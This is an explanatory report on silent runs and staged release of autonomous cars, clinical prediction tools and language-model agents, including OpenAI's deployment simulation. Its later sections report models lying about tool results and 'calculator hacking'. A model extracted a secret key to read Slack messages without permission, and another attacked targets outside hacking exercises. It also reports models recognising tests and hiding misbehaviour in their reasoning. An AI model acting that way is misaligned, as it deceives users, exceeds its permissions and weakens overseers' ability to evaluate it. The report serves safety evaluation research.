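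Zhao and colleagues suggest a better source of confidence, a simple backup that safely stops the car when the main system goes wrong. If the backup uses no machine learning, engineers can check it by conventional methods. Those checks can justify some confidence before road testing, but a silent run won't add much to it, because the backup never has to stop the car during the run.

The prior evidence also has to apply to the system under test. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts that strong prior confidence could make the amount of testing feasible, but requires all of the testing to use the same version of the software. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much more driving an update would need. If the first version has driven 69 million miles without a death and the company is 99% sure that the update is no more dangerous, the update would need about 19 million more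 miles. If the company is only 80% sure, it would need about 170 million, more than the first version needed from scratch. This is because the company's 90% confidence was in the first version, and it has only a weaker belief about how the two versions compare. The same figures apply to moving an unchanged car from one city to another.

If the company's only prior belief is that the cars are probably 100 times safer than people, the cautious method can't support a claim that they are 200 times safer, however far they drive. Once people have died, it can also require far more driving than the ordinary method. In an example with 43 deaths, showing that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers takes about 5 billion miles with the ordinary method and about 79 billion with the cautious one.

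Betschinske and colleagues are more sceptical about prior evidence. They found no standard way to turn experience with earlier vehicles into a prior probability, and note that a small software change can greatly alter how a car behaves. Until one exists, they recommend a prior that favours no failure rate over any other, which gives the same distance as the 3/n rule. Their advice seems right for a machine-learning system whose developer retrains it every few weeks, but too strict for a system with a simple, well-tested backup that stays the same between versions.

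They see more promise in studying the events that come before a failure. An automatic braking system brakes unnecessarily only after it has wrongly predicted a collision. If it makes such a prediction once per 1,000 kilometres, and one in 10,000 of them leads to braking, it brakes unnecessarily once per 10 million kilometres. The developer can measure the rate of false predictions after a short silent run. But to show that no more than one in 10,000 leads to braking, the developer needs about 30,000 false predictions, none of which leads to braking. Collecting those takes 30 million kilometres, the same distance as testing for unnecessary braking directly. The method saves driving only if the false predictions can come from elsewhere, such as recordings made with earlier cars. The developer then has to show that the new system's false predictions are of the same kind.

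## Silent runs of language models and tool-using agents

Developers of language models can reuse old records more easily than carmakers, whose recordings from earlier cars help only if the new system goes wrong in the same ways as the old one. The transcript of a conversation contains nearly everything the model received, so a developer can cut it off after a user message, give the first part to a new model and read its reply.

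This is replay, not silent deployment in the strict sense, but its log has the same form as a silent deployment's. The older model, whose reply the user received, takes the operator's role, and the new model's reply, which no user sees, is the proposed action.

### What changes when the output is text

An agreement rate is of little use here because two good replies to the same question rarely match word for word. Each reply has to be graded separately. When there are hundreds of thousands of replies, the grader is usually another language model with written instructions on what to look for.

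For some harms, the log contains everything the developer needs. If a model claims to have searched the web when it didn't, the false claim is the event the developer wants to count, so no outcome is missing, unlike for the 10,000 disputed chest-pain patients. Outcomes are missing again when the developer wants to know how a reply affects people. A grader can recognise a reply that encourages a lonely user to rely on the chatbot, but can't tell from it whether the user would have stopped seeing friends.

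The user's next message also depends on the model's reply. Suppose the older model asked a user for her income before helping with a tax form, and she typed it in. If the new model would have guessed her income instead, her answer doesn't fit the conversation it would have had, so the rest of the transcript can't be used to test the new model.

Silent runs are harder to do when the model uses tools. Suppose a shop runs an AI agent silently beside its customer service staff. In live use, the agent would look up an order, decide that the customer is owed a refund, issue it and email the customer. Looking up the order is harmless, but the refund and the email are *write actions*, which change something outside the model, so the shop has to block both. If the blocking software returns an error, the agent may look for another way to pay the customer, which it wouldn't have done in live use. If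 the software falsely reports that the refund went through, the agent may check the account and find no refund. If the software ends the run at the refund, the log won't include the email the agent would have written.

### How far to continue

The simplest method is single-step replay, in which the developer gives the new model a recorded history, has it write the next reply, and scores only that reply. Each test starts from a real situation, but one that arose under the older model. Single-step replay can therefore miss errors that build up over a conversation, much as a silent run misses a car's slow drift out of its lane. Suppose a new model flatters users slightly in every reply, and after twenty replies a user is convinced he has made a great discovery. Single-step replay would show only slight flattery, because each reply would follow a history of the older model's measured replies.

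Restarting from a recorded state suits agents better. The developer restores the files as they were at that point in the task and lets the new agent work on the copy, where it can edit and delete files without harming anything real. The agent has to deal with the results of its own actions. But a copy of a company's code doesn't include its live database, the websites it depends on or the colleagues who would answer the agent's emails.

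To go further, the developer needs another model to play the user or make up the tools' responses. The test can then run for as long as the developer likes, but its results depend on how realistic the simulator is, as they did with simulated drivers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes tests that use simulated users to check how the company's models handle mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance. The conversation develops in response to the model's replies, and graders check every reply. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use, because it made the simulated users adversarial and built the tests around cases that existing models handled badly. The tests can show that a long conversation may cause a model to respond badly, but not how often this will happen.

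### OpenAI's deployment simulation

OpenAI has also used single-step replay to forecast how often a new model will misbehave once it is released. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, call the method *deployment simulation*. It has five steps:

1. **Sample.** The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the older model. It keeps each message and everything before it, which together form the *prefix*, and removes the rest.
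2. **Reply.** The new model writes the next reply.
3. **Audit.** Automated software searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. **Forecast.** Graders with fixed instructions label the new replies for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share they flag is the forecast.
5. **Check.** After release, the same graders label real conversations with the new model, and the developer compares the two rates.

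Williams and colleagues at OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four models from August 2025 to March 2026. Their main test was a forecast for GPT-5.4 based on conversations with GPT-5.2. It covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were mostly types of disallowed content, such as hate or sexual material, and nine were forms of dishonesty and related behaviour, such as lying about what a tool returned. They also applied the method in hindsight to GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5, did the grading.

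They compared the forecasts with two simpler methods. One used OpenAI's existing tests, which consist of hard prompts chosen because earlier models had misbehaved on them. The other assumed that each rate would be the same as the previous model's.

### How well the forecasts did

The most important question for a release decision is whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues could compare the simulation with the hard prompts for nine kinds of disallowed content across three releases, 27 cases in all. In 13 of these, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13, and the hard prompts did so in 7.

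Only 4 of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4. Three of the 13 are about extremist content. The hard prompts produced no violations of this kind from any of the models, so they predicted no change, which counted as a miss each time. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 and the hard prompts in 7 of 10. The forecasts for extremism also rest on very few violating replies, since a rate of 1.3 per 100,000 means two or three in a sample of 200,000.

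A more serious limitation is that nobody knows before release which rates will change by at least 1.5 times, so a developer can select cases only by the size of the forecast change. In the 14 cases where the real change was smaller than that, the simulation got the direction right in 8 and the hard prompts in 9. In the rounded published figures, the simulation forecast a change of at least 1.5 times in 12 of the 27 cases. It got the direction right in 10 of those 12, and the real change was also at least 1.5 times in 7. A large forecast change is therefore a good reason to investigate, but a poor guide to how much the rate will change.

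The forecasts of the rates themselves were less successful. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needlessly asking the user to confirm | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Stating facts the model's own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
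| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method's most accurate forecast was for lying about tools. The rate more than tripled, almost exactly as the simulation predicted. Its least accurate forecast was for *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted a rate far below GPT-5.2's, but the real rate was more than three times GPT-5.2's and 21 times the forecast.

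To judge all 20 forecasts together, Williams and colleagues used a score that depends on how likely each forecast made the observed count. If graders flag K of N replies and the forecast rate is p, the score is

−[K × ln(p) + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] / N

Lower scores are better. In 11 of the 20 categories, the simulation scored better than the assumption of no change, but its overall average was slightly worse. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about 66% of the time (p = 0.66). The forecast for stating false facts hurt the simulation's average most, and without that category its average would have been slightly better than that of the no-change assumption. The simulation did well on lying about tools, and without that success its average would have been worse by a much wider margin.

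OpenAI's blog post about the study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports that the forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5. Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates on a logarithmic scale, across all three releases. But some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, so any method that gets this rough order right will have a high correlation. For the 20 GPT-5.4 categories, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast.

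Assuming no change works well for rates that barely move, and 9 of the 20 rates changed by a factor of less than 1.5, but this assumption can't provide a warning that a behaviour is getting worse. Among the 11 rates that changed more, the simulation's forecast was closer than the no-change assumption for 8. The simulation is therefore more useful for finding behaviour that may be getting much worse than for estimating rates in general.

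### When OpenAI made the forecasts

Williams and colleagues registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before they first looked at the real rates. OpenAI's blog post calls the forecasts pre-registered but doesn't mention that the second set was made after the release.

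They then found two mistakes in their own figures, one in the estimates from the hard prompts and the other in GPT-5.2's rate of stating false facts, which they had entered as 74 instead of 267.7 per 100,000. Both mistakes had favoured the simulation, and they published the results before and after correction:

| Version of the forecasts | p-value against no change | p-value against hard prompts |
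|---|---:|---:|
| Registered before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Registered after release, before anyone saw the real rates | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After correcting the mistakes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

They don't treat the 0.047 as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the results. The first row matters most for a release decision because it shows the only forecasts OpenAI had when it released the model, and those didn't clearly beat either simpler method.

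### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real service, or because users of the new model send it different messages. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own conversations after release. Write r(5.4 → 5.2) for GPT-5.4's simulated rate on conversations with GPT-5.2, r(5.4 → 5.4) for its simulated rate on its own conversations, and r(5.4) for its real rate. Then

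r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

The left side is the total error. The first factor on the right is the error from changed inputs, because both rates use the same model and simulation. The second is the error from the simulated environment, because both rates are for GPT-5.4 in its own conversations. The two errors can cancel, so a forecast could be exactly right by luck if changed inputs doubled it and the environment halved it.

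The largest errors came mostly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was generating the replies with different software from the real service's. They say they have since fixed this.

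The error from changed inputs also helps show whether simulating one step is enough. GPT-5.4's own conversations contain its earlier replies and the users' reactions to them, whereas the GPT-5.2 conversations contain GPT-5.2's replies and the reactions to those. If the earlier replies mattered a lot, the two sets of prefixes should have given very different rates. The rates differed by at most a factor of about 2.5, and part of that may come from changes in the users or the season. This is fairly good evidence that, in ordinary chat, replaying a similar model's conversations doesn't distort the rates badly. Williams and colleagues also found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns, though they describe those experiments as preliminary. Neither finding covers an agent that takes hundreds of steps by itself, or a new model that people use for quite different tasks.

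A developer can't split the error this way before release, because the new model has no real conversations yet. But the developer can test the simulation on an older model whose real rates it knows. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on that model's own conversations. It reports that the simulation was typically off by a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for dishonesty and similar behaviour. Some of the errors for dishonesty and similar behaviour were too large to be chance. This check can reveal a poor simulation, but it can miss a fault that matters only for behaviour the older model doesn't show.

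Comparing two simulations removes any error that affects both models equally. OpenAI therefore compared a simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol with one of GPT-5.5, and forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. It counted a change as significant if one at least that large would occur by chance less than 10% of the time, and did not correct for testing many categories. About one in ten unchanged categories could therefore appear to have changed.

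OpenAI never properly checked its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because, according to the GPT-5.6 card, it had changed the simulation so much that the old forecasts were no longer comparable with the real rates. Improving the method is sensible, but a developer who changes both the simulation and the measurement after every forecast can't build a record of accurate predictions. OpenAI could avoid this by keeping the old graders and measurements until it has scored the forecasts made with them.

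### What the forecasts leave out

The chat study covers only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It leaves out ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, software that calls the model directly, the coding agent Codex, OpenAI's employees, temporary chats and conversations with file attachments. Williams and colleagues applied these exclusions to both the real and the simulated conversations, so even a perfect match between them would not show how the model behaves for an Enterprise customer who uploads a contract.

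OpenAI also states that in these experiments the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure at exactly that rate would be absent from more than a third of samples of 200,000 replies, yet a service that handled 100 million messages a day would have about 500 such failures daily. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to cause problems and using weights to correct for it, but they leave this to future work. OpenAI still relies on adversarial testing for rare and severe failures.

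The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has succeeded once, in hindsight. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the automated audit, applied later to a simulation of that model, would have found it before release. Williams and colleagues call this limited evidence because it involves a single, fairly common behaviour. When they audited 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations, they found nothing new. They calculated that a new behaviour occurring in more than about 1 in 35,000 replies would probably have shown up at least ten times. But they assumed that the audit catches any behaviour that appears at least ten times, which one past success can't establish.

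Outsiders can't repeat the main study without OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tested a substitute, *WildChat*, a public collection of conversations that people had with older OpenAI models in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to share. They used 100,000 of these conversations as prefixes for each of three newer models. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. In 64% of comparisons between two models, the estimates correctly predicted which would misbehave more, compared with 50% for guessing.

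Outside auditors also lack a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering, because OpenAI doesn't publish it. Without it, the average error for dishonesty and similar behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance. An auditor could use WildChat to roughly identify which failures are common in a chatbot, but a 64% success rate is too low to settle which of two models is safer.

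### Simulating the tools

A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, many of which depend on files and services that have changed since the original task. Letting an unreleased model use the live systems would risk the damage the developer is trying to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4 simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex, for which they had the complete code from that time.

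The simulating model could use four kinds of information:

- the original record of the task, so that an identical tool call could get the identical response;
- a copy of the code from that moment, in which it could run commands that needed no outside connection;
- a database of past tool calls and their responses;
- read-only access to network services.

To measure realism, the researchers showed another copy of GPT-5.4 the real continuation of a task and a simulated one, in random order, and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of the four kinds of extra information, and 49.5% when the simulator had all four. Random guessing would give 50%.

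The 11.6% shows that the judge could recognise a poor simulation, which makes the 49.5% more convincing. But another judge might notice more, and a convincing simulation may still give the wrong rate of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the original record helps least when the new model does something the old one didn't. Those are also the cases where a developer most needs an accurate response. They also simulated GPT-5.4's own coding tasks, and the model misbehaved about as often as it had in the real ones, though OpenAI describes the rates as only just within the margin of error.

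OpenAI has since used the method for three releases. In the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the judge picked the simulated version 47.5% of the time. The figure was 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. OpenAI used a newer model as the judge in those two tests, so the drop may be due to a better judge rather than a worse simulation.

The simulation forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that a user would not expect and strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. When employees began using the model, OpenAI saw increases of a similar size. For GPT-6 Astra, the simulation forecast fewer such actions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 34 in 54,218 simulated tasks, against 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks, a difference too large to be chance. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications,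 and Astra extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking permission.

These counts also depend on the grader's accuracy. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI tested its grader on 21 real tasks that people had judged to be this serious, and it gave them the right severity 97.6% of the time. OpenAI then removed the relevant kind of misbehaviour from the grader's instructions to see how well it would handle a new kind. The grader still rated 95% of the serious cases as at least moderately bad, but it rated fewer than half as serious. People mainly reviewed the cases that the grader rated as serious, so they could have missed more than half of the serious cases of a new kind.

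### Evaluation awareness

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently than it would in real use. To measure this *evaluation awareness*, Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of its own conversations and asked whether each came from real use or a test. It classed 5.4% of the real conversations and 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 99% to 100% of the transcripts from conventional evaluations. Conventional evaluations were often recognizable by their format, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

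*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* also reports that the model's reasoning mentioned being in a test of its alignment in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones. A reply under the paper's LessWrong version suggests why the simulated rate is lower: models tend to suspect a test when a tool returns an error or a file changes unexpectedly.

GPT-5.2 evidently doesn't see most simulated chats as tests, but it might still be able to tell them from real ones. A model could class 5% of each as tests and still pick out the simulated chat every time if it saw the two side by side. Single-step replay of a chat also ends after one reply, so the model has no chance to notice that its reply had no effect. An agent has that chance, because it can send a message and wait for an answer, write to a database and read the entry back, or compare a server's clock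 with the dates in the conversation. The 5.4% and 5.1% rates are therefore weak evidence about whether an agent would notice that its actions change nothing.

The results for GPT-6 Astra give more reason for concern. In simulated coding tasks, its reasoning showed awareness of being tested 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks and 0.76% in the original records. Those records came from a mixture of other models, so part of the gap may be due to differences between models rather than between real and simulated tools. OpenAI also found almost identical rates of *metagaming*, meaning any reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the model, in real and simulated use. OpenAI considers the judge's 42.6% a better sign of whether the simulation is recognisable. But that figure measures whether another model could identify the simulation from a finished record,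 so it doesn't establish whether Astra suspected one while working.

OpenAI repeated its comparison using only the tasks in which neither model's reasoning showed awareness of a test. Astra still took 57% fewer seriously objectionable actions than GPT-5.6 Sol, so test awareness visible in Astra's reasoning doesn't explain its better result. The check can't rule out test awareness that doesn't appear in a model's reasoning. This limitation matters more for Astra than for earlier models, because OpenAI also found that Astra's reasoning is less likely to reveal misbehaviour and that Astra is much better at controlling what its reasoning contains.

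A model's awareness that it may be in a test could bias the results in either direction. The model may behave well to pass, or may take risks because it believes that nothing is real. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) observed the second behavior when it gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which other models simulated every tool. In 60 of 499 runs whose instructions didn't mention internet access, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise, for example by trying to slip malicious code into other people's open-source software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs.

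In its reasoning, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified a flaw in it. If Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that nothing is real, the 60 attacks are much weaker evidence that it would attack in live use. But in earlier security incidents, models from other companies wrongly stated that parts of a real environment were simulated, then went beyond what they were allowed to do. AISI is running further experiments to measure how much believing the environment is simulated affects Astra's behavior.

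## Deciding what the evidence permits before the system acts

After a silent run, someone has to decide what the system may do next. The choice is rarely between full control and none, because a log may support one kind of action and not another. A reviewer could set out the case for the chest-pain system like this:

| Claim | Evidence offered | Assumption it needs | Finding that would defeat it | Next test |
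|---|---|---|---|---|
| It runs correctly | Answers on time for 99.5% of eligible patients | The live version will have the same data, software and load | The software treats a missing test result as a zero | Send orders for invented patients through the live route |
| It matches the reference standard | Scores on all disagreements and a random sample of agreements | The standard is right, and the doctors' treatment did not alter it | The system and the doctors miss the same heart attacks | Score fresh cases, with reviewers who see neither decision |
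| Its actions would cause little harm | An estimated 65 heart attacks at home, against the doctors' 80 | The 10,000 disputed patients are no sicker than those whom both would send home | Many disputed patients have heart attacks after admission | A trial among disputed patients, or a safer substitute |
| The whole operation would be safe | Forecasts of admissions and warnings | People will work as they did when they couldn't see the output | Doctors ignore the advice, or stop checking patients themselves | Show the advice to a random half of the doctors |

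The zero in the first row comes from a real case in *Development to implementation to evaluation*, which describes a silent check of software that sorts patients into four groups for a clinical trial. In 4 of 25 randomly chosen cases, vital signs were missing and the medical record system had recorded them as 0. The team changed the rules so that the software would not classify such patients, then checked 25 more cases and found no errors. A clean sample of 25 rules out only error rates above about 11%, but checking the first 25 cases took little work and caught a fault that affected about one in six of them.

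The 300 heart attacks among the disputed patients are reason enough not to let the chest-pain system send anyone home, but the log supports using it only to warn doctors who are about to send home a patient it would admit. Of the 5,000 patients whom only the system would have admitted, 25 had heart attacks at home, so about one warning in 200 would be right. How many patients like those 25 would be helped depends on what doctors do with the warnings.

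### How people react to advice they can see

Doctors often don't act on accurate predictions. *Model-Guided Decision-Making for Thromboprophylaxis and Hospital-Acquired Thromboembolic Events Among Hospitalized Children* (Walker, French and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial that randomised 17,427 stays at a children's hospital in Nashville. Every day, a model estimated each child's risk of a blood clot. In the control group nobody acted on the estimates, so that half of the trial was like a silent run. The model did well there, with an AUROC of 0.80, and flagged 86% of the stays in which a clot occurred. In the other group, a blood specialist reviewed the flagged children and advised the treating team whether to start a blood thinner.

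| Flagged stays in the advised group | Number |
|---|---:|
| Flagged as high risk | 974 |
| Reviewed by a specialist (weekdays only) | 490 |
| Blood thinner recommended | 287 |
| Blood thinner started | 74 |

Clots occurred in 0.9% of stays in the advised group and 0.7% in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. Patients received the treatment in only 74 of the 974 flagged stays in the advised group (8%), so the trial hardly tested whether acting on the predictions prevents clots. A silent run could have forecast the number of flagged stays, since the model flagged a similar number (932) in the control group, but it could not have forecast how few would lead to treatment.

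If the chest-pain doctors also followed a quarter of the warnings, and picked them no better than chance would, the hospital would admit 1,250 more patients and prevent about 6 of the 25 heart attacks that happen at home.

Ignoring a warning can be the right decision, and an analyst needs expert review to tell when it is. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that checks clinicians' work at 16 clinics in Kenya. A panel reviewed 1,000 of the model's most serious alerts and rated 92% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%. The panel judged the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it to be justified in only 28.4% of cases.

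**Over-reliance** is harder to spot because, as *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* points out, users' actions may closely match the risk scores whether users thought carefully or not at all. Doctors in the chest-pain hospital might also come to rely on the absence of a warning. A doctor who is unsure about a patient could enter "send home", see no warning and take that as clearance. If this led doctors to send home one in ten of the disputed patients they used to admit, another 1,000 patients would go home. About 30 of them would have heart attacks if the rate found after admission also held at home. That is five times the number the warnings would prevent.

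A silent run can count the warnings that staff would receive, but the number may differ once the software is live. *Generating evidence using electronic alerts during routine care* describes a London heart-failure trial in which clinicians received more alerts than expected. After 20 days, the organisers stopped the alert from appearing whenever someone opened a patient's chart. When another hospital system added an HIV-risk model to its alerts, the number of alerts rose almost eightfold, according to *Association of an HIV-Prediction Model with Uptake of Preexposure Prophylaxis*. More patients received preventive drugs, but the study couldn't show how the extra interruptions affected other care.

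The number of outputs also doesn't show how much work they cause. *High Time for Pathology AI* warns that silent deployment can't directly establish whether pathologists would have less to do or report faster. Advice may well save time, as it did in the experiment by Gallifant and colleagues, where research staff took a median of about four minutes to label a note with the system's help and seven without it. That saving appeared only once people could see the output.

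Overloaded staff may mute alerts, which changes what the system can achieve. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* modelled this for the second version of Epic's sepsis model. With muting, the AUROC fell to 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Patients who went on to develop sepsis had often set off false alarms earlier, and muting those alarms also hid the later, correct alerts. A silent run won't detect this effect if it scores every output as if a doctor would see it.

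Loss of skill takes longer to appear, and early results may point the other way. In an earlier study of the Kenyan tool, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) found that the share of visits whose first entries set off a serious alert fell from 45% to 35%. They think the clinicians were learning, but some of the fall may instead reflect clinicians learning what the software looks for, since it raised a serious alert whenever vital signs were missing.

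The silent log records how doctors at the chest-pain hospital decided before they had help, so it provides a baseline for both kinds of change. After six months of live use, the hospital could switch off the warnings on randomly chosen shifts and compare the doctors' unaided decisions with those in the log. It could also give the doctors invented cases in which the system is wrong, to test whether they still check its advice.

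### Accurate predictions and uncertain benefits

Researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center ran a suicide risk model silently, then tested it in a randomised trial. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which took place in three kinds of neurology clinic. When the model estimated a patient's risk of attempting suicide in the next 30 days at 2% or more, the software randomly showed either a pop-up alert or a note in the patient's summary panel.

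| | Forecast | Observed |
|---|---:|---:|
| High-risk visits per week in each group | 15 | 11 |
| Clinicians chose to assess suicide risk, pop-up | 20% | 42% |
| Clinicians chose to assess suicide risk, summary panel | 5% | 4% |

Only the first forecast came from the silent run. The other two were hypotheses about how clinicians would behave, and the one for the pop-up was too low by half. Even so, clinicians chose to make an assessment in 121 pop-up visits but documented one in only 63 of them.

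The trial found no recorded suicidal thoughts or attempts in either group within 30 days, so it can't show whether the alerts helped anyone. The model's predictions may also have been much too high for neurology patients. The 294 patients in the summary-panel group had an average predicted risk of 3.3%, which would mean about ten attempts. No attempts were recorded, even though few of these patients received an assessment that might have prevented one, but some may have been missed.

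Better decisions don't always produce a measurable benefit either. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the Kenyan tool, and independent doctors found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among those who had it. This was not a silent trial, because clinicians saw the tool's alerts, although the paper describes it as running "silently in the background". In the later randomised trial, treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, Agweyu and colleagues estimated 23% lower odds of failure with the tool, with a range from 45% lower to 8% higher. About 98% of patients in both groups avoided failure, which leaves little room for improvement. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that detecting a modest gain in such a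 setting would take more than 100,000 patients.

Live systems sometimes speed up care. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reviews a trial in a Thai hospital in which sepsis alerts raised the share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%. In another trial, an early warning combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the median wait for antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. Patients also spent more days alive and out of hospital. The message may explain part of the improvement, and a silent run of the warning alone would not have tested the message's effect.

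How researchers form comparison groups affects what a result can show. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* reports that 1.06% of patients had a cardiac arrest when staff responded to an alert within 24 hours, compared with 2.07% when they did not. But the staff's response determined which group a patient belonged to. Staff may have responded more often to patients they could still help, and patients whose hearts stopped before anyone could respond may have ended up in the no-response group. The chest-pain example has the same problem, since the people who chose the action knew things that are not in the record.

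### Releasing the system in stages

*From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a review of AI in women's health, recommends following a silent run with a small pilot of the workflow, and then with a study that measures patients' outcomes against a comparison group treated at the same time. At each stage, the chest-pain hospital should write down what it expects and what would make it stop. For a hospital that sees 200 patients with chest pain a day, the plan might be:

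| Stage | What the system may do | Forecast | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent run | Record its proposals | 10 warnings a day, had anyone seen them | More than 1 answer in 200 is late |
| Visible advice | Warn a random half of the doctors before they send a patient home | 5 warnings a day, a quarter of them followed | Warned doctors admit fewer of the patients whom the system would send home |
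| Reversible action | Order a repeat blood test and hold the discharge until a senior doctor decides | 10 holds a day, with a median delay of an hour | The median delay passes two hours, or a hold can't be cancelled |
| Wider use | Do the same in other hospitals | The same rates, adjusted for each hospital's patients | Required data are missing, or results leave the agreed limits |

The stopping rule for visible advice is meant to catch over-reliance. Doctors now admit about 15% of the patients whom the system would send home. If the warned doctors admitted a tenth fewer of these patients, their rate would fall to just under 14%. The hospital would need about six months of data to have a good chance of detecting a drop that small, and longer if doctors differ a lot from one another.

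A forecast that turns out wrong should prompt an investigation even when the result looks good. At Vanderbilt, twice as many clinicians as expected responded to the pop-up, which could overwhelm a clinic staffed according to the forecast. The hospital might adjust the alert, as happened in the London trial, but it should record the change and write a new forecast.

Teams need to set stopping rules before launch, because the people who would later have to stop the system are often those who argued for it. Walker and colleagues had a committee review safety every six months but set no stopping rules in advance. This gap is common, and *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of reviews, concludes that practical standards for when and how to act on monitoring results remain incomplete.

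The third stage depends on the actions being reversible. A doctor can cancel a blood test, and a shop's AI agent could hold each refund for an hour so that staff can stop it. But no one can undo a death at home or recall a sent email. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends that the first real use of an agent require explicit human approval, limited privileges and a fallback that staff have tested. The hospital can test its fallback by switching the system off during an ordinary shift.

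Cars need different stages, because a driver can't read and judge a new proposal every tenth of a second. A developer can instead limit self-driving to certain roads, speeds and weather, and keep a safety driver ready to take over.

### A trial of the disputed patients

None of these stages lets the system send home a patient whom the doctors would admit. To justify that, the hospital would need to know what happens to such patients at home. *Artificial Intelligence in the Fight Against Antimicrobial Resistance* describes the same gap in a study of 5,706 children in emergency departments. When the models classed a child as low-risk, they were right more than 96% of the time. But nobody withheld antibiotics because of these classifications, so the study did not show that withholding them would be safe.

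The most direct test would be to send home 1,000 of the 10,000 disputed patients, chosen at random, and follow them closely for 30 days. If they resemble the patients whom both the system and the doctors would send home, about 1 will have a heart attack. If the rate found after admission also holds at home, about 30 will.

Those results are so far apart that chance would rarely make one look like the other. The hospital could decide beforehand to stop the trial at the third heart attack. The trial would then have only an 8% chance of stopping if the true rate were 1 per 1,000, but would almost certainly stop if it were 30 per 1,000.

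If two or fewer patients in the trial have heart attacks, the 95% upper bound on the rate among disputed patients is at most 6.3 per 1,000. That is at most 63 heart attacks among all 10,000 disputed patients and about 118 in total, within the plan's limit of 130. But passing would not show that the system is as safe as the doctors. It would be as safe at a rate of 2.5 per 1,000, and a system with exactly that rate would pass more than half the time. Even with no heart attacks in the trial, the upper bound would be 3 per 1,000, still above that threshold. If the true rate were 1 per 1,000, the hospital would need to send home about 6,000 patients to have an 85% chance of showing that the rate is below 2.5 per 1,000.

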